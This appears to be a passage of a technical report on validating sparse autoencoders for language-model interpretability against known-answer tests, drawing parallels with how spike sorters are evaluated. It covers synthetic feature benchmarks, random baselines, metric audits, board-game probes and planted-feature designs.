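| Metric | Errors it can reveal | Errors it can miss | Evidence |
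|---|---|---|---|
| SNR | spikes too small to sort reliably | merges, splits, spurious units with large spikes | predicted accuracy for three of five sorters; many of Kilosort2's spurious units had a high SNR |
| Refractory violations | false spikes, merges of neurons active at the same time | splits, missed spikes, merges of quiet neurons or of neurons active at different times | predicted accuracy for one of five sorters; a filter removed 54 of 147 spurious units and 4 of 245 good ones |
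| Isolation distance and L-ratio | splits, overlap with neighboring units | merges that form a single cloud, undetected spikes | a related overlap estimate gave 2.6% false spikes where violations implied 12% |
| Amplitude cutoff | spikes below the detection threshold | spikes lost in overlaps or assigned to other units, many small burst spikes | no estimate possible for 15% of the Allen Institute's units |
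| Presence ratio | neurons lost or split because of drift | losses spread evenly over the recording | higher for Kilosort4, which also had higher recall on hybrid data |
| Stability | arbitrary splits, if the test disturbs the spikes | merges, phantom neurons made of synchronous spikes | 75% for a constructed split with a true F1 score of 70% |
| Agreement between sorters | most spurious units | errors that sorters share, real neurons that only one sorter finds | nearly all spurious units in one simulation came from a single sorter |
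| Human curation | duplicates, visible contamination, drift | merges of neurons with nearly identical spikes | two experts agreed on 64% of units |
| Trained classifiers | errors that the training labels identify | errors that the people who made the labels overlooked | UnitRefine and fixed cut-offs accepted very different numbers of units |

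## Sparse autoencoders tested on data with known features

Researchers can test a sparse autoencoder (SAE) much as they would test a spike sorter on a simulated recording. They choose a set of feature directions, generate activations as sparse sums of those directions, train the SAE on the activations alone, and compare its latents with the features they chose. In 2022, researchers at the AI safety company Conjecture did this on toy data with twice as many features as dimensions. Their SAE recovered nearly all the features with the right sparsity penalty, but when the penalty was too weak, it could reconstruct the data well and still get the features wrong.

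### How SynthSAEBench generates activations

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a much larger test. Their standard data set has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Each feature is a random direction, adjusted slightly to reduce its overlap with the others. So many directions can't all be at right angles in 768 dimensions, and on average a feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its closest neighbor. (Garcia and colleagues used the same measure to compare templates; 0 means a right angle.)

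The program generates each activation in four steps:

1. It decides which features fire. For each feature it draws a number from a normal distribution, and the feature fires if the number exceeds τᵢ = Φ⁻¹(1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is the feature's firing probability and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. A feature with a probability of 2.5%, for example, fires when its number is above 1.96. The numbers for different features are weakly correlated, so some features tend to fire together.
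2. It gives each active feature a random strength, on average between 4 and 5.
3. It applies a hierarchy to 10,880 of the features, which form 128 trees with four branches at each node. A feature such as "golden retriever" can fire only if its parent, "dog", does. At most one child of each parent fires at a time, and its strength rises and falls with the parent's.
4. It adds everything up: a = Σᵢ cᵢ dᵢ + b, where cᵢ is the strength of feature i, dᵢ is its direction and b is a constant offset.

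The firing probabilities are very uneven, like word frequencies, ranging from 40% for the most common feature to 0.05% for the rarest. About 34 features are active at a time.

The SAEs in the standard test have 4,096 latents, a quarter as many as there are features, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect a real language model to have more features than any SAE has latents. Training each SAE on 200 million activations takes 15 to 20 minutes on a single graphics processor, so they could repeat every run with five random seeds.

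### Scoring directions and firing

An SAE can find a feature's direction but misidentify when the feature is active, so the benchmark has two main scores. The first, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), measures directions. The Hungarian algorithm pairs latents with features one to one, and the MCC is the average absolute cosine similarity of the pairs. The second is an F1 score for firing. It matches each latent to the feature with the most similar direction, even if another latent has the same match, and compares the activations on which the two fire.

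Both scores are averages over latents, whereas SpikeForest averages over neurons. A meaningless latent therefore lowers the scores, but a missed feature does not. An SAE with 4,096 perfect latents would score 1 on both measures while missing the other 12,288 features.

### Good reconstruction with the wrong features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared five architectures, which differ mainly in how they keep the number of active latents small:

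- The standard SAE penalizes the sum of the latents' values.
- JumpReLU sets a latent to zero unless its value exceeds a learned threshold.
- BatchTopK keeps only the largest values across a batch of activations, so the number of active latents can vary from one activation to the next.
- The Matryoshka SAE works like BatchTopK, but its first 128, 512 and 2,048 latents must also reconstruct the activations on their own. This pushes general features into the first latents.
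- Matching pursuit selects latents one at a time, in the same way that template matching selects spikes.

None of the SAEs recovered the features perfectly. The Matryoshka SAE was best at recovering both the features' directions and when they fired, with an F1 of up to about 0.88, but it reconstructed the activations poorly. Matching pursuit reconstructed them best but did poorly on both directions and firing. JumpReLU and BatchTopK scored in between, with nearly equal results. Allowing more latents to be active raised recall and lowered precision.

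To find out how well the features could be detected, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained a simple classifier on the true labels for each of the 4,096 most common features. The classifiers' mean F1 was 0.974. This result, like the best ellipsoid for tetrode spikes, shows that the data contained the information needed to detect the features. An SAE is trained without labels, so some of the gap between its score and the classifiers' may be unavoidable.

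The shortage of latents probably also explains part of it. If two features often fire together and only one has a latent, the SAE can reduce its reconstruction error by mixing some of the second feature into that latent. When the researchers made the features more correlated, most of the SAEs explained more of the variance, but their F1 scores fell slightly. The researchers don't consider the shortage unfair, because SAEs for real models presumably face it too.

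The failure of matching pursuit was new. The researchers varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 with the number of features fixed. With fewer dimensions, the features overlap more, and the other architectures explained less of the variance. Matching pursuit explained more, but its scores for directions and firing fell. Its flexible search apparently found combinations of wrong directions that added up to the right activation. On a real language model, where only the reconstruction can be checked, the higher explained variance would have looked like an improvement.

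Template matching works well in spike sorting, so the problem may lie in how the SAE learns. A spike sorter usually learns its templates first, by grouping similar spikes, whereas a matching-pursuit SAE learns its directions through the search, trained only to reconstruct its input.

### One latent for every feature

Korznikov and colleagues gave each SAE enough latents to represent every feature. Their data have 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and each SAE has 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones. The features fire independently and have no hierarchy. They count a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with the direction of at least one latent is above 0.8.

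In the simpler version, all the features fire equally often. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 features; BatchTopK found 3. A fourth architecture, TopK, recovered 99.9% of them. It keeps exactly the 20 largest latents for every activation, while BatchTopK keeps an average of 20.

TopK's success shows that the features were recoverable from these data. It is also a little surprising, because the true number of active features varies with a standard deviation of about 4.5, which makes a fixed limit of 20 wrong for most activations. Korznikov and colleagues think the strict limit helps because it leaves the SAE fewer alternative ways to reconstruct the data.

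In the second version, firing probabilities range from about 3 in a million to 6%. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three architectures recovered the 7–9% mentioned at the start of the report, with about the same variance explained. The SAEs found mainly the most common features, much as spike sorters tend to miss neurons that rarely fire. Learning a rare feature does little to reduce the total reconstruction error.

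Korznikov and colleagues argue that more realistic data would only make the task harder, since theirs have no correlations. But their data are harder than SynthSAEBench's in another respect, because the features are much more crowded. With 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the average similarity between a feature and its closest neighbor works out to about 0.36, compared with 0.15 in SynthSAEBench.

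Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four architectures on SynthSAEBench. TopK again did best, with an average similarity between true and learned directions of 0.64 when 20 latents were active and 0.83 when 100 were. Matryoshka did worst, with 0.31 and 0.38. On the same data, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found Matryoshka to be the best of the architectures they tested, which didn't include TopK. The two groups also used different training settings, and Korznikov and colleagues' score doesn't require one-to-one matching. As with spike sorters, the ranking seems to depend on such choices, so neither study settles which architecture is best.

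### When recovery is impossible

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies mathematically when an SAE can recover the true features. Its simplest example has three features in two dimensions. The first feature has one dimension to itself, and the other two point in opposite directions along the second. If the features have strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the activation is (0.5, 0.2), because the last two largely cancel.

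An SAE that has learned exactly the right directions then outputs strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The feature that was strongest now appears weaker than the first, and the third appears to be absent. The reconstruction is still perfect. No encoder could do better on this activation, because true strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 would have produced the same two numbers. A preference for few active latents makes the problem worse because it favors the wrong answer. Spike sorters have the same difficulty with two templates of opposite sign on the same electrodes.

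In general, if x lists the true strengths and the columns of W are the feature directions, this SAE reports

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀW x)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The entries of WᵀW off the diagonal are the overlaps between features, and they cause the errors. With three features spaced 120 degrees apart, each overlap is −1/2, and strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 come out as 0.3, 0 and 0.

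The errors disappear if only one feature is active at a time. Cui and colleagues prove that if no two features have a positive overlap, recovery becomes exact as each feature's probability of being active approaches zero. If there are also as many latents as features, the solution is unique apart from the order of the latents.

The artificial data sets are far from this limit, with 20 or 34 features active at once. TopK still found nearly all the directions when the features fired equally often, so such extreme sparsity isn't necessary for learning directions. The theorems cover a simpler SAE with no sparsity penalty and the same weights in its encoder and decoder. In the examples, the SAE has the right directions but gives the wrong strengths, an error that a score for directions alone would miss.

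### What artificial features can establish

SAEs were designed for data made of sparse, linear features. If an SAE can't recover the features from data built to have this structure, the method is at fault.

These tests cannot show that real networks contain such features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso go too far when they conclude that the bottleneck is SAEs and not the hypothesis that models represent concepts as directions. Their results show that SAEs would have trouble even if the hypothesis were true. The hypothesis could still be false, which would be an additional problem for SAEs trained on language models.

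They acknowledge that some concepts may not correspond to single directions, and that nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they are correlated. People who simulate spikes, by contrast, can compare them with spikes from real neurons. To get a known answer inside an actual network, researchers have to train or compile a network for the purpose.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the artificial data are realistic. On SAEBench, which uses real language models, Matryoshka SAEs again do well despite poor reconstruction, and matching pursuit again does poorly despite good reconstruction. Classifiers trained on labels also outperform SAEs on real models. This suggests that SAEs have some of the same weaknesses in both settings, but quite different artificial data might produce the same rankings. SpikeForest also found that simulations can get the typical errors wrong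 even when they include detailed models of cells.

### Random baselines on real models

In a test without known features, Korznikov and colleagues asked whether the usual scores could at least distinguish a trained SAE from a partly random one. Unlike Heap and colleagues, who had randomized the language model, they left the model intact and randomized part of the SAE in one of three ways. They fixed the decoder's directions at random values, let the directions move but kept their cosine similarity with a random starting point at 0.8 or higher, or fixed the encoder's weights at random values. They trained the rest of each SAE as usual.

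They compared these versions with fully trained SAEs on four measures, including variance explained and sparse probing. Sparse probing selects the one or few latents that best separate texts with a concept from texts without it, then measures how accurately a simple classifier can detect the concept from those latents alone.

In automated interpretability, a language model writes a description of each latent, and a second model uses that description to predict which texts activate the latent. Causal editing, based on a test called RAVEL, replaces some of the latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". Ideally, the model being studied then places Paris in Japan but still writes that people there speak French.

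The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, with 160 active latents.

| Version | Variance explained | Sparse probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Directions kept near a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

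Automated interpretability scores averaged 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the one whose directions stayed near their random starting values. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs, so a good score is not enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

The word "match" overstates the paper's results. Its headline figures use the best baseline for each measure, and no single baseline in the table equals the trained SAE on all of them. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons for variance explained, 21 of 30 for sparse probing, and 20 of 30 for causal editing. Each of these tests used only three training runs, so they may have missed some real differences.

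The most successful baseline is also less random than it sounds. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has practically no chance of lying within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of any random starting direction. But a latent can still move partway toward a feature. A latent that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction can reach 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By chance, the closest of the 73,728 latents would reach only about 0.09. When the researchers raised the required similarity with the starting direction to 0.95, which still allows 0.31 with such a feature, the sparse probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the causal editing score from 0.73 to 0.68.

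An earlier summary of the work by Korznikov and colleagues stated that SAEs fail to reliably decompose a network's internals. The revised paper presents the findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs and explicitly states that they are not a verdict on SAEs in general. This narrower conclusion fits the evidence better.

The closest thing to a reply is *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), an audit of SAEBench that describes the two studies as complementary. Chanin compared a published SAE for Gemma-2-2B with two damaged versions. One had its directions shuffled among the latents, and the other had entirely random weights but the same number of active latents.

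| Version | Sparse probing, five latents | Automated interpretability | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Directions shuffled | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.29 |
| Fully random | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.29 |

The fully random SAE did clearly worse on every measure, so the scores respond to training. But shuffling the directions did not change the scores for sparse probing or automated interpretability, since both depend only on when latents are active. This helps explain why Korznikov and colleagues' SAE with fixed random directions did so well at sparse probing, since its encoder was fully trained and the test did not use its directions.

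### Checking the metrics against the truth

The main part of Chanin's audit resembles the comparison of quality metrics with true accuracy in spike sorting. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on the SynthSAEBench data, using the same five architectures at seven levels of sparsity. The controls were three degraded SAEs and a perfect one, whose latents were the 4,096 most common features. Chanin then calculated three types of SAEBench metric for every SAE and checked whether each metric ranked the trained SAEs in the same order as their true quality. The test couldn't include automated interpretability or RAVEL, which need real text or a real language model.

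The first was sparse probing. The classifiers had to detect single known features or combinations such as "feature 17 and feature 1,098", rather than concepts such as "written in French".

The second, Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP), tests whether an SAE separates related classes. It trains a classifier for each of several classes, such as four professions, then sets to zero the latents whose removal most harms one classifier. The score is that classifier's loss of accuracy minus the average loss for the others. On the artificial data, the classes were four features with the same parent.

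The third, Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR), starts with a deliberately biased classifier. If all the doctors in the training data are men and everyone else is a woman, a classifier for "doctor" may learn to detect gender. The test removes the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the accuracy gap between the biased classifier and an unbiased one closes.

The table shows the rank correlation between each metric and the true score for directions (MCC). A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the reverse order.

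| Metric | Few latents | More latents | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features (1, 4 or 16 latents used) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combinations (1, 4 or 16 used) | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| TPP (10, 100 or 500 removed) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR (10, 100 or 500 removed) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing was a fairly good measure of how well an SAE recovered the true features, but it was often too easy. With 16 latents, accuracy on single features was above 0.99 for almost every trained SAE, while their true MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The classifier can compensate for a mediocre SAE by combining several impure latents and fitting its own threshold, so a near-perfect score doesn't mean that any one latent matches the feature.

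At its standard setting of 10 removed latents, TPP was almost uncorrelated with MCC, and its correlation with the true F1 score was −0.69. It correlated more strongly with MCC on rare features that the SAEs had no latents for (0.42) than on common ones. On three variants of the artificial data, however, its correlation with MCC for common features was between 0.65 and 0.77. Each of these figures comes from only nine SAEs, and four of the nine were controls, extreme cases that make a high correlation easier to get. Still, the near-zero correlation may depend partly on the data set.

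SCR did better at its standard setting, but it ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones. This is possibly because a perfect SAE needs only one latent for the unwanted attribute, so removing ten also deletes up to nine other features, some of which the classifier may need. That would also explain why the correlation turned negative when the test removed hundreds of latents. On the variants of the data, SCR's correlation with MCC among trained SAEs ranged from 0.90 to −0.10, but these values are rough because each variant had only five trained SAEs.

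Chanin also followed four SAEs for Gemma-2-2B through training. When the test removed 50 or more latents, TPP scores for all four fell as training continued. SCR scores fell for two of them even at the metric's standard setting. Chanin takes this as a sign that the metrics are faulty, since a trained SAE should be better than a barely trained one. That is plausible but not certain, because the experiments with matching pursuit showed that better reconstruction can come with worse features. The evidence from artificial data is stronger because the true quality of those SAEs is known.

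Scores also vary by chance. When Chanin repeated the standard TPP test five times on one unchanged SAE, the average score was 0.025 and the standard deviation 0.010. By Chanin's formula, the scores of two SAEs would have to differ by about 0.039, more than the average score, to tell from a single run of each which was better. For a version of sparse probing with 113 tasks instead of five, a difference of 0.008 was enough, on scores of about 0.80.

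Even that may not be enough for small design changes. Chanin trained four similar Matryoshka SAEs three times each, and only 7 of 34 scores reliably distinguished differences between the designs from random variation between runs. Four of the seven measured reconstruction, two came from the larger sparse probing test, and one came from RAVEL. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) uses the same two tests to evaluate SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and averages the results over five training runs.

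## Designing a known-answer test for a real network

To test how well a sparse autoencoder (SAE) recovers features that a network learned by itself, researchers need something like paired and hybrid recordings. The equivalent of a paired recording would be a network for which another source shows what it represents at a given moment, and the equivalent of a hybrid recording would be a real network's activations with a known signal added.

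### A task with labeled concepts

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which the language model GPT-2 Small completes with "Mary". Earlier research found that the model relies on three attributes: the name that appears once, the name that appears twice, and which of them comes first. The sentences follow a template, so all three attributes are known for every sentence.

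From these labels, the researchers computed a direction for each value of each attribute. For example,

u(Mary) = average activation when the answer is Mary − average activation over all sentences

The overall average plus the three relevant directions approximates the activation for any sentence. To change the answer from Mary to Mike, the researchers subtract u(Mary) and add u(Mike). They count the edit as accurate if the model then predicts the same word as it does when they insert the activation from a matching sentence about Mike.

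An SAE has to make the same edit by changing at most two latents. Among SAEs trained on the task's own sentences, standard SAEs did markedly worse than the labeled directions, but TopK SAEs came close, as did Gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a latent is active and how strongly. Standard SAEs trained on general web text did even worse, as did an SAE whose directions stayed fixed at random values. This test therefore distinguishes learned directions from random ones better than sparse probing with one latent did.

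An edit can be accurate even when one latent merges several attributes. If an SAE had one latent for every combination of names and order, swapping one latent for another would give a perfect edit but overwrite the whole activation. Makelov and colleagues therefore also measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removed. Attributes were also split across latents. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that the order of the names, which has only two possible values, was spread over at least ten latents.

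The labeled directions are computed from the same activations the SAE is given, so they are more like the best ellipsoid of Harris and colleagues than a pipette recording. The test also assumes that the researchers chose attributes the model uses, and finding those attributes takes a lot of prior work on each task. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) applies a similar test to many more concepts, each a word paired with its grammatical role, such as "see" as the verb. As expected, TopK SAEs matched these concepts less well than SAEs trained with the labels.

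### Games with a known board

The rules of a board game determine the position after every move, so researchers know what there is to represent. OthelloGPT is a small language model trained on 20 million random but legal games of Othello, given as lists of moves without board positions.

There is still good evidence that the model's activations encode the board. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on labeled activations) identified the state of a square with 99.4% accuracy. After the researchers removed the probe's directions from the activations and trained a new probe, accuracy fell to 33%, which is chance for three possible states. Other researchers have changed the model's next move by editing its representation of the board. Together, a known state, a readable signal and an effect on behavior are about as close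 as a network comes to a paired recording.

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained more than 500 SAEs on each of two models, OthelloGPT and a similar chess model, and scored them on coverage and board reconstruction. To compute coverage, they found the latent with the highest F1 score for each property of the board, such as "there is a knight on f3", and averaged these scores. This is the best-match rule from spike sorting. For board reconstruction, they selected every latent with a precision of at least 0.95 for a property, then counted the property as present whenever any of those latents was active. A property split across several latents can therefore still score well.

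| | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best SAE, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Best SAE, random network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Linear probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The gap between the SAEs' two scores suggests that many of their errors are splits, in which latents are precise but active for only some of a property's occurrences. A researcher could repair these splits by grouping the latents, but it is much harder to tell which latents belong together without labels, and the reconstruction score relies on the known board for this.

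The usual scores didn't reflect some real differences between SAEs. Those with 8,192 latents represented the board better than those with 4,096, but the two sizes scored equally well on sparsity and on how well the model still predicted moves.

A good score can also come from simple clues. In the chess model's first layer, where probes find little information about the board, the reconstruction score was 0.52 because many pieces still stood on their starting squares. Shi and colleagues note that it fell to 0.01 when those squares were left out. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) proposes a more systematic check for Othello, where discs change color during the game. The check estimates how well one could predict a square from facts such as who last played there, without working out any color changes. Only accuracy above that level is evidence that the network tracks the board.

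A low score, on the other hand, may occur because the network itself represents the property poorly. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) argues that a network should represent a board square less well when that square doesn't affect which moves are legal next, because training then rewards the information only indirectly. Missing a property should count against an SAE only if a probe can find that property.

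In the newest of these studies, *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) went beyond the position of the discs. They inserted illegal moves into Othello games and tried to detect them without labels, by comparing how far the activations shifted from move to move before and after each point. A randomly chosen illegal move scored higher than a randomly chosen legal one 68% of the time with the raw activations and about 75% with the latents of the best of eight SAE designs, and several other designs also helped. This is evidence that SAEs can be useful, but it doesn't test whether any single latent corresponds to a rule.

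### Networks built around a known answer

Researchers can also choose the answer first and then build a network to match it. Tracr is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Compiled weights may look quite different from learned ones, so *InterpBench* (2024) trains networks to follow the same programs. It contains 85 such networks, plus one trained on a simplified version of the circuit that GPT-2 uses for the Mary and John task.

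The training relies on interchange interventions. The researchers run a network on two inputs, copy the part that should hold a certain variable from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes as the program predicts. They also check that copying parts that should not matter leaves the output unchanged. All the networks passed both checks in every validation case. This makes the known answer unusually certain, but it mainly covers which parts of the network do what, so it suits methods that search for circuits better than SAEs, which look for directions within one part.

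In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built a better test for SAEs. They trained a five-layer language model on children's stories. In each MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately, they allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons to be active at a time. Each active neuron adds its own fixed direction to the MLP's output, so the output is a sparse sum of known directions, as SAEs assume. The neurons are also fairly easy to interpret, scoring 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.61 for an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

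The researchers then gave an SAE the right number of latents and active latents. The average cosine similarity between a neuron's direction and the closest latent was only 0.465. A transcoder, which predicts the MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing the output from itself, reached 0.709. The closest of 8,192 random directions in this 256-dimensional space would average about 0.24.

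The transcoder had an advantage that it would not have on most networks. It computes a weighted sum for each latent, keeps the 8 largest sums and adds up the corresponding directions, which is almost exactly what this MLP does. A perfect solution was therefore available to it by design, much as a spike sorter has an advantage on simulations that share its assumptions. Even so, its directions were on average about 45 degrees away from the true ones.

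In a separate experiment, the researchers trained an ordinary MLP to imitate the sparse one. Each neuron in the copy mixed about 150 of the sparse MLP's neurons. Such a copy could be a harder test, because its function comes from known units that are no longer visible in single neurons.

### Planting a feature

A hybrid test would leave the network alone and add a known direction to its activations:

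h′(t) = h(t) + c(t) v

Here h(t) is the original activation for token t, v is a unit vector, and c(t) is the planted feature's strength, which is zero except at tokens the experimenter chose. The SAE has to be trained on activations that contain the planted feature, just as a sorter has to process the hybrid recording, because there is no reason to expect an SAE trained beforehand to have a latent for v.

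In an invented example, the experimenter plants the feature in one of every 1,000 tokens. An SAE trained on 500 million tokens, a typical number, then encounters it 500,000 times. The test text has a million tokens and 1,000 planted firings. The best-matching latent is active 1,400 times, including 700 of the planted firings:

precision = 700 / 1,400 = 0.50

recall = 700 / 1,000 = 0.70

accuracy = 700 / (1,000 + 1,400 − 700) = 0.41

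Chance can't explain the match, since an unrelated latent with 1,400 firings would share only one or two with the planted feature. The comparison also needs no timing tolerance, because tokens are discrete. But latents have graded values, so the result depends on the threshold above which a latent counts as active. Karvonen and colleagues tried thresholds from 0 to 90% of each latent's maximum. If a higher threshold removed 600 false firings and 50 true ones, precision would rise to 0.87 and accuracy to 0.59, while recall would fall to 0.65. The experimenter should choose the threshold using separate text.

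To investigate the 700 false firings, the experimenter can run the same SAE on the original activations, without the planted feature. If the latent is still active at 650 of those 700 tokens, it probably also represents something in the network's own activations, which the SAE has merged with the planted feature. Another latent may be active at some of the 300 planted tokens that the first one missed. If a second latent is active 250 times, always at those tokens, the SAE has split the feature. Together, the two latents have a recall of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.56.

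The experimenter should also compare the latent's direction with v, although a close match doesn't guarantee that the latent fires when it should. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment with artificial features in which 22 features each had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.90. Two of those latents never fired when their feature was present, and the number rose to as many as 17 in a deliberately damaged SAE.

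In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran a related test by editing text. They selected latents that were more active on reasoning than on other text, then inserted a few words associated with each latent into passages without reasoning. This activated 45% to 90% of the latents, depending on the model and data. Many supposed reasoning features may therefore respond mostly to particular words. The experiment tests the labels people give to latents, not whether the SAE recovered a known feature, because the researchers controlled the words and not a direction inside the network.

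If the planted direction v is random, it may also have little effect on later layers. The test would then measure how well the SAE separates mixed signals, but not whether it finds what the network uses. Experimenters can instead plant a behavior, for instance by training a model to switch to French after a made-up word. They then know when the behavior should occur and what it does, but they have to estimate its direction, and the network may not store it as a single direction.

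A planted direction can be misleading even if it changes the output. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where an edit combined two components. One reflected the concept but had no effect on the output, while the other could affect the output but was normally inactive. The edit changed the output by connecting them through a route the network had not been using.

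| Test | Closest type of recording | What researchers know | What they don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled task | paired, but without a second instrument | a few attributes of each sentence | whether the network divides the task up in the same way |
| Board game | paired | the complete position at every move | what else the network represents |
| Network trained to follow a program | simulated | which parts carry which variable | how each part stores it |
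| Network with sparse neurons | simulated | every direction and when it is active | whether ordinary networks are similar |
| Planted direction | hybrid | direction, strength and timing of the added feature | all the network's own features |
| Planted behavior | no close counterpart | what triggers it and what it does | the direction, if there is one |

### Controls for a planted test

Spike sorting and the studies above suggest several controls.

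- **Strength.** An activation in Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 entries. If activations varied equally in all directions, their spread along any one direction would be 1/48 of their typical length. A planted feature with a tenth of that length would stand out by 4.8 standard deviations. Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, so the experimenter should measure the spread along v and report the ratio, like the SNR of a spike.
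- **Rarity.** If that feature is present in one of every 1,000 tokens, it contributes only about 0.001% of the total variance, so an SAE has little reason to learn it, even though it is easy to detect once you know the direction. The test should therefore include both common and very rare features.
- **Correlated features.** Suppose the experimenter plants a general feature 1,000 times and adds a more specific one at 400 of those tokens, each with a strength of 1. With the right directions, the latent values add up to 1,400. If the SAE instead uses one latent for the general feature alone and another for the combination, the reconstruction is equally good and the sum is only about 1,166. The sparsity penalty favors the wrong answer, in which the general latent misses 400 of its 1,000 firings. This error is called absorption, and independent features would not reveal it.
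- **Independent donors.** *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) took some of the true directions for its artificial data from a trained SAE. This makes the directions more realistic, but it may favor similar SAEs, as hybrid recordings can favor the sorter that found the donors. Labeled averages, probes and random directions are safer sources.
- **A perfect decomposition.** In the network with sparse neurons, the neurons themselves are a perfect answer. In a planted test, the experimenter can at least add a latent with the right direction and firings to an existing SAE. A quality metric that gets worse as a result is suspect, like the one in Chanin's audit that ranked a perfect SAE below 11 trained ones.
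- **A random decomposition.** An SAE with random directions, and one trained on a network with random weights, show how much of a score requires no learning.

### How far the comparison with neurons holds

Spike sorting and neural network decomposition already share a method, the sparse autoencoder. Tolooshams, Dey and Ba (2019), in *Deep Residual Autoencoders for Expectation Maximization-inspired Dictionary Learning*, built one that sorts spikes. On a paired recording from rat hippocampus, it did about as well as an established sorting method. On simulated recordings of four neurons, it recovered the templates, although it started from noisy versions of the true ones. A competing autoencoder reconstructed the voltage very well but learned the wrong templates.

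Demba Ba, one of its authors, later worked on the OthelloGPT study. Between those two works, in *Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Ba described sparse autoencoders for brain data and for language models as parallel efforts and asked whether their components are the true ones. Ba also proposed using games and puzzles to study both brains and networks. None of these three works compares how the two fields validate their decompositions. The idea that a planted feature can serve the same purpose as an added spike is an inference from the two literatures, and it has weak points.

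The biggest difference from spike sorting is that a neuron exists whether or not anyone sorts the recording, and researchers can touch it with a pipette or see it under a microscope. A probe for a feature reads the same activations as the SAE and is trained to detect whatever concept the researcher labeled. If the probe and the SAE disagree, the network may organize the information in a third way. Board games reduce this problem because the position exists independently of the network, but how the network stores that position remains an open question.

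Spikes add up in a recording because of the physics of electric fields in tissue, but it is a hypothesis that features add up in a network. A planted feature adds up by construction, so success in a planted test can't confirm that the network's own features add up too.

Features have no refractory period either. A latent for "legal text" may be active at every token of a contract, so two firings in a row don't indicate an error. Most concepts in language have no comparably strict rule, but some other domains do. A chess position has only one white king, so if the latents for "white king on e1" and "white king on g1" are active together, at least one of them is wrong. Researchers can count these conflicts, like refractory violations, without labeling each position, and could use a set of labeled positions to check how well the count predicts accuracy.

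Adding a spike to a recording doesn't change the activity of the other neurons. Planting a feature in a network leaves the other features unchanged only in the layer where the experimenter adds it, since activations there depend only on earlier layers. The addition changes activations in later layers, and if the model is writing, it may also change the text it generates. A test of an SAE should therefore use the layer where the feature was planted, because later layers no longer have a simple right answer.

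In other respects, networks are much easier to study than brains. Researchers can record every activation, repeat a run exactly and change one thing at a time. No cells are out of reach, and a network with fixed weights does not drift. They can also change a latent and observe the effect on the output, although this requires some care. If they replace the activation with the SAE's edited reconstruction, they also delete everything the SAE failed to reconstruct. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the difference:

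h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

where D contains the latents' directions, and z and z′ are their values before and after the edit. Even then, removing a latent may have no effect because another part of the network does the same job.

A complete recording of a piece of brain would let one trace each spike to a cell, but a complete recording of a neural network doesn't identify its features. It gives the activations of artificial neurons, many of which respond to several unrelated things, which is why people use SAEs.

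### Two explanations for the failures

When SAEs give poor or unstable results on a real network, the methods may be immature, or the network may have no clean set of features to find.

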